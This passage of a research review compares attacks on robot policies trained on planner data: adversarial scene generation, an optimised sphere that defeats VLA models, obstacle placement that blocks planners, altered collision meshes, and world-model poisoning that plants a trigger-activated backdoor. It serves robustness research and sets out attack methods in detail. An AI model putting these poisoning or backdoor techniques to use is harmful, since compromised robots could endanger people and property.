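Traffic prediction is at best an analogy for a robot that learns from a planner. Oezen recommended planner-generated data as protection against attacks but never ran an attack, and Zhu and colleagues' comparison of two planners did not include one either. Agarwal and Chinchali (2022), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control*, appear to have come closest to a direct test. They gave a network either more planner-labelled scenes or scenes chosen to make it fail, then counted collisions.

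### More scenes or harder scenes

In Agarwal and Chinchali's system, a network predicts the robot's next waypoints from an image and its recent waypoints, and model predictive control steers the robot along the predicted waypoints. The network learns from a classical planner that is given the obstacles' exact positions, so this is behaviour cloning with waypoints in place of actions. In the simplest task, a simulated robot crosses a flat square with elliptical obstacles, and the network receives a 100-by-100-pixel greyscale image.

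The attack rearranges the scene instead of altering individual pixels. A generative network turns a short list of numbers $v$ (20 of them in this task) into an image of a scene. The attacker replaces $v$ with a new list $\bar v$, chosen to minimise

$$-J(\bar v) + \kappa\,\|v - \bar v\|^2 .$$

Here $J$ is the controller's cost when it follows the waypoints that the network predicts from the new image. The cost sums control effort and deviations from the waypoints, so it is only a proxy for a collision. The second term keeps the new scene similar to the old one. The weight $\kappa$ acts as a perturbation budget but sets no hard limit. Every stage is differentiable, so the attacker can compute the gradient of the cost with respect to the scene. The attacker takes ten gradient steps per scene and keeps the result with the highest cost, in which the obstacles have usually moved into the robot's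 intended path.

Once the obstacles have moved, the old waypoints are wrong, so the planner computes new ones for each altered scene.

All the networks started from the same 7,000 planner-labelled scenes. Agarwal and Chinchali then added 10,000 examples of one of three kinds: ordinary scenes with planner labels; copies of existing scenes with random changes to contrast, brightness and blur; or adversarial scenes that the planner had relabelled. The table gives the number of test scenes, out of 2,200, in which the robot hit an obstacle. The shifted scenes have larger obstacles that are closer together.

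| Examples added | Ordinary scenes | Shifted scenes | Adversarial scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 389 | 585 | 1,058 |
| 10,000 ordinary, planner-labelled | 314 | 552 | 1,044 |
| 10,000 with image augmentation | 321 | 489 | 933 |
| 10,000 adversarial, planner-labelled | 334 | 422 | 623 |

Adding ordinary scenes reduced collisions by 19% in ordinary conditions but by only 1% under attack, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding the same number of adversarial scenes instead reduced collisions under attack by 41%, and performance in ordinary conditions was nearly as good. The paper reports larger improvements, such as 69% over the original network, because it divides the difference in collisions by the smaller count. Even the best network hit something in 28% of adversarial scenes, compared with 15% of ordinary ones.

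Agarwal and Chinchali appear to have built the adversarial test scenes against the original network only, so the attack was not adaptive. This strengthens the negative result for additional ordinary data, because scenes optimised against a different network should have been easier for the retrained one, yet it collided about as often as the original. It weakens the positive result for adversarial scenes, because a new attack on the network retrained with them might find arrangements that defeat it. Agarwal and Chinchali also do not report how often the planner collided, so some of the adversarial scenes may have had no good path.

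A supporter of planner-generated data could fairly object that the 10,000 ordinary scenes came from the same distribution as the first 7,000 and so added no new kinds of scene, whereas much of the appeal of planners is that they can label almost any scene. The last row of the table partly supports this objection, because the planner also labelled those scenes, which the attack had chosen. The experiment had no group with randomly placed larger, closer obstacles, so it doesn't test whether the attack's choice of scenes mattered. It also had no group that learned from human demonstrations, so it doesn't test whether planners are a better or worse source of data than people.

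In a second task, a simulated arm reaches for a ball while avoiding boxes. The groups differed in size, with 30,000 additional ordinary scenes, 20,000 augmented scenes and 10,000 adversarial scenes. The network trained on adversarial scenes still had a lower control cost than the one trained on augmented scenes, by 29.1% in shifted scenes and 36.2% in adversarial scenes.

The third task, steering an aircraft along a runway, is closer to an attack on the image. The adversary changes the runway's appearance but not the aircraft's position, so the correct answer stays the same and no planner is needed. Training on these images improved control cost at night by 36.2% over ordinary augmentation, although the network's other training images were all taken in the afternoon. However, the generative network that makes the adversary's images had been trained on night images, so the adversary could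 produce scenes resembling the test. The generative network also probably can't produce most of the fine pixel patterns that Kalra and colleagues used.

### An adversarial sphere in RoboTwin

Tests on VLA models involve much larger policies but provide less direct evidence about the effect of the data's source. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* introduces the Universal Adversarial Object, a textured sphere with a radius of 3 centimetres. The attack targeted $\pi_0$ and RDT, a diffusion-based VLA model with 1.2 billion parameters, on 13 two-armed tasks in the RoboTwin simulator. The attacker has no access to gradients, so it makes a small random change to the whole texture, runs the task with that change and with its opposite, and uses the difference in damage to choose the next texture. The damage score combines task failure, deviation of the gripper's path and abrupt changes of direction.

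The table shows success rates averaged over the 13 tasks. The easy setting has a clean tabletop, and the hard one adds unfamiliar lighting, materials and irrelevant objects.

| Model | Easy, no sphere | Easy, sphere | Hard, no sphere | Hard, sphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDT | 60% | 27% | 33% | 2% |
| $\pi_0$ | 77% | 37% | 36% | 2% |

The sphere lowered average success by 31.2 to 39.9 percentage points, depending on the model and setting. The models lost about half their successes on a clean table and nearly all of them in the hard setting, where the scene was cluttered. Clutter and lighting alone lowered $\pi_0$'s success as much as the sphere alone did. A policy with poor robustness to natural variation may therefore have little margin left under attack.

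The experiment did not include a plain sphere as a control, but its tests of weaker textures partly make up for this. A texture optimised only to cause abrupt changes of direction lowered success by 8 to 12 points. If a plain sphere would do no more harm than that, the full attack's pattern accounts for at least 23 points of the loss in every setting. On a physical two-armed robot, the attack with a printed sphere also lowered average success over five tasks, from 43% to 18% for RDT and from 60% to 28% for $\pi_0$.

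The attack paper does not explicitly state what data the two models learned these tasks from. It says the simulator comes with expert trajectories, and its description of 50 available tasks with easy and hard settings matches the second version of RoboTwin. *RoboTwin 2.0* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) generates expert trajectories automatically. A language model writes a program for each task and corrects it after trial runs in simulation, and motion planning supplies the movements. Hugging Face's *RoboTwin 2.0* documentation gives the official protocol as training on 50 clean demonstrations per task, and the installation includes the planner cuRobo. However, the attack paper cites an early version of *RoboTwin* (2025), which combined simulated and real-world data collection.

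Both models probably had extensive pretraining on other robot data and then learned the RoboTwin tasks from about 50 planner-generated demonstrations each. If so, fine-tuning on planner data can leave a policy very easy to attack. The result does not show whether human demonstrations would have done better or worse, because no matched group was trained on them. Fifty demonstrations in clean scenes are also a weak test of the argument for planners, which depends on large and varied datasets. RoboTwin 2.0 includes more than 100,000 trajectories and can vary clutter, textures, lighting and table height, so testing the same sphere against policies trained on this more varied data would be straightforward.

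### Obstacles that leave almost no path

An attacker can also defeat the planner. Tang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Occluding the Solution Space*, place a few small boxes to block as many of a robot arm's possible movements as they can. The method needs the arm's geometry and a view of the scene, but no access to the planner or policy.

The attack begins by sampling 15,000 collision-free configurations of the arm and recording which parts of the workspace the arm occupies in each. It gives more weight to configurations that are far from obstacles and leave the arm free to move in many directions. This produces a weighted map of the space the arm uses most. The attacker then adds five-centimetre boxes one at a time between the start and the goal, placing each one where it covers the most remaining weight on the map. The boxes must stay at least ten centimetres from the start and the goal,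 so the attacker cannot simply cover the target.

Tang and colleagues tested two VLA models and three sampling-based planners. They ran the planners in three simulated scenes, with 500 runs per condition. The table gives success rates, and its first row shows the range across planners and scenes.

| Target | Five random boxes | One chosen box | Three chosen boxes | Five chosen boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
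| Classical planners | 73–99% | 62–83% | 22–65% | 0% |
| OpenVLA | 43% | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 52% | 47% | 14% | 0% |

If the boxes leave no collision-free path, no policy can complete the task without moving them, so imitating a planner more accurately would not help. Robustness to this attack would have to come from the robot's hardware, from permission to push obstacles aside, or from a person who clears the table.

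The zeros do not prove that no path existed, however, because each planner had one five-second attempt and sampling-based planners are slow to find narrow passages. Given more time, a planner might have found a way through, and demonstrations of such paths could be useful for training a policy.

With three boxes, OpenVLA failed every time, while the planners still found a path in 22% to 65% of attempts. If the scenes were comparable, much of OpenVLA's failure was avoidable, and training on planner demonstrations in crowded scenes might reduce it.

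The planners and VLA models also failed in different ways. When a planner found no path, it reported failure and the robot stopped safely. The VLA models hesitated near a box, drifted into contact with it and then oscillated or froze. Many planner-generated datasets keep only successful runs, so a policy trained on them would have no examples from which to learn to stop safely when the way is blocked.

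A planner may fail even when a path exists. Vemprala and Kapoor (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Optimization based Planners*, studied a hostile robot that acts as a moving obstacle to a robot using trajectory optimisation. The hostile robot seeks positions that make the other robot's cost function very steep in some directions and almost flat in others. The optimiser then needs many more steps and may stop before finding a solution. Even with a single obstacle on a two-dimensional map, some obstacle positions made the planner fail.

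A network that imitates such a planner does not run the optimisation, so it should not inherit this weakness directly. But the planner would produce poor demonstrations of these scenes, or none, and an attacker might be able to predict the resulting gap in the training data.

### Corrupted simulators and world models

Generating data in software also lets an attacker interfere before the policy exists. This is data poisoning, which changes what the policy learns.

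A simulated object usually has two shapes, a detailed one for drawing it and a simpler one, the collision mesh, for computing contact. The two legitimately differ because computing contact on the detailed shape would be slow. In *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) altered only the collision meshes, as someone who publishes free models in an online library could. The objects look normal, but a policy trained on them learns to grasp shapes that the real objects do not have.

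The developer is unlikely to notice the altered meshes, because tests in the same simulator use them too. For nine household objects, policies trained on altered meshes succeeded in 89% of trials in the altered simulator, about as often as ordinary policies in a correct one. When the correct meshes were restored, their success rate fell to about 32%. On a physical arm with printed copies of three objects, ordinary policies succeeded from 93% of starting positions, compared with 32% for policies trained on altered meshes.

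These policies learned by reinforcement learning, not by imitating a planner. Xu, Xiao and colleagues expect the attack to extend to demonstrations generated in a simulator with altered objects, though they did not test this. It likely would, because a planner would compute its grasps from the wrong shape, and the simulated runs that filter out failed plans would use that shape too. Demonstrations by people inside a simulator would have the same problem, so the vulnerability comes from simulation in general.

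Simple defences worked poorly. Four geometric comparisons of the two meshes each missed at least six of the nine altered objects when set to flag about 5% of normal ones. The vision-language model GPT-5 caught seven of the nine but also flagged 41 of 78 normal objects.

Some developers generate training data with a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will look after an action or an instruction. Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, made small changes to video frames in otherwise safe demonstrations so that a world model would produce harmful training data from them. They carried out the full attack on one policy, which learned a simple navigation task by reinforcement learning inside a world model. When they altered 5% of the starting images, the policy performed normally until it saw the attacker's chosen trigger,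 and then tended to take the attacker's preferred action.

Rathbun and colleagues tried to make a world model generate videos of a robot mishandling nine dangerous objects, for example by putting a metal fork on a plate meant for the microwave. This worked in 4% of attempts on average when the camera angle was familiar and the instruction was specific, and in 42% when the angle was unfamiliar and the instruction was vague. The videos were too unrealistic to train a VLA model on, so the effect on a finished VLA policy is unknown. The attacker also needs the world model's parameters. A planner working in a physics simulator avoids this risk because it does not use a world model, although altered collision meshes could still affect it.

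### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares policies trained on planner demonstrations with policies trained on human ones under attack. A decisive experiment would train one architecture, from the same starting weights, on equal numbers of demonstrations of the same tasks. Using four kinds of training data would distinguish between the main explanations.

| Training data | Compare with | What the difference measures |
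|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | – | – |
| Planner demonstrations | Human demonstrations | The source of the data |
| Planner demonstrations with recoveries | Planner demonstrations | Disturbances and corrections |
| Planner demonstrations with adversarial images | Planner demonstrations | Training on attacks |

Two more groups would make the results easier to interpret. Human demonstrations with adversarial images would show whether those images help without a planner. Planner demonstrations with random patches would show how much of the benefit comes from optimised patterns and how much from any unfamiliar object in the image.

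All the demonstrations should come from the same simulator and begin from the same starting positions. Otherwise, a difference in robustness between policies trained on human and planner data might come from using real or rendered images, or from narrow or wide coverage. Robomimic would be a practical choice because it already has human demonstrations, and Kalra and colleagues have attacked policies trained on them. Recoveries make a demonstration longer, so the researchers should repeat the comparison with equal numbers of frames. They should also measure action entropy, since a planner's greater consistency could improve clean success without making the policy harder to attack.

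The experiment must use adaptive attacks, optimising new perturbations against each finished policy with the same amount of computation. At least one attack should be of a different type from those in the training images, because a defence trained on one type of patch can fail against another. Random perturbations of the same size would provide a control. The attacks should also cover several attack budgets, because the experiment cannot rank the policies if they all fail every trial.

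The results for each policy should include clean success, success under ordinary disturbances and success under attack, because the size of the drop in success can be misleading on its own.

Repeating the experiment with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 demonstrations would test the scarcity argument. If the argument is right, success under adaptive attack should rise steadily with the number of ordinary planner demonstrations. Otherwise, only clean success should rise, much as extra planner-labelled scenes helped Agarwal and Chinchali's robot only when it was not under attack. Recovery data should help most against attacks that end partway through the task.

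With about 350 trials per group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 30% success rate from a 40% one at the usual 5% significance level. It would also need several training runs per group, because Kalra and colleagues' results varied widely between random seeds. At one or two cents per simulated trajectory, 10,000 planner demonstrations would cost at most $200 in computing, so the main expense would be the human demonstrations.
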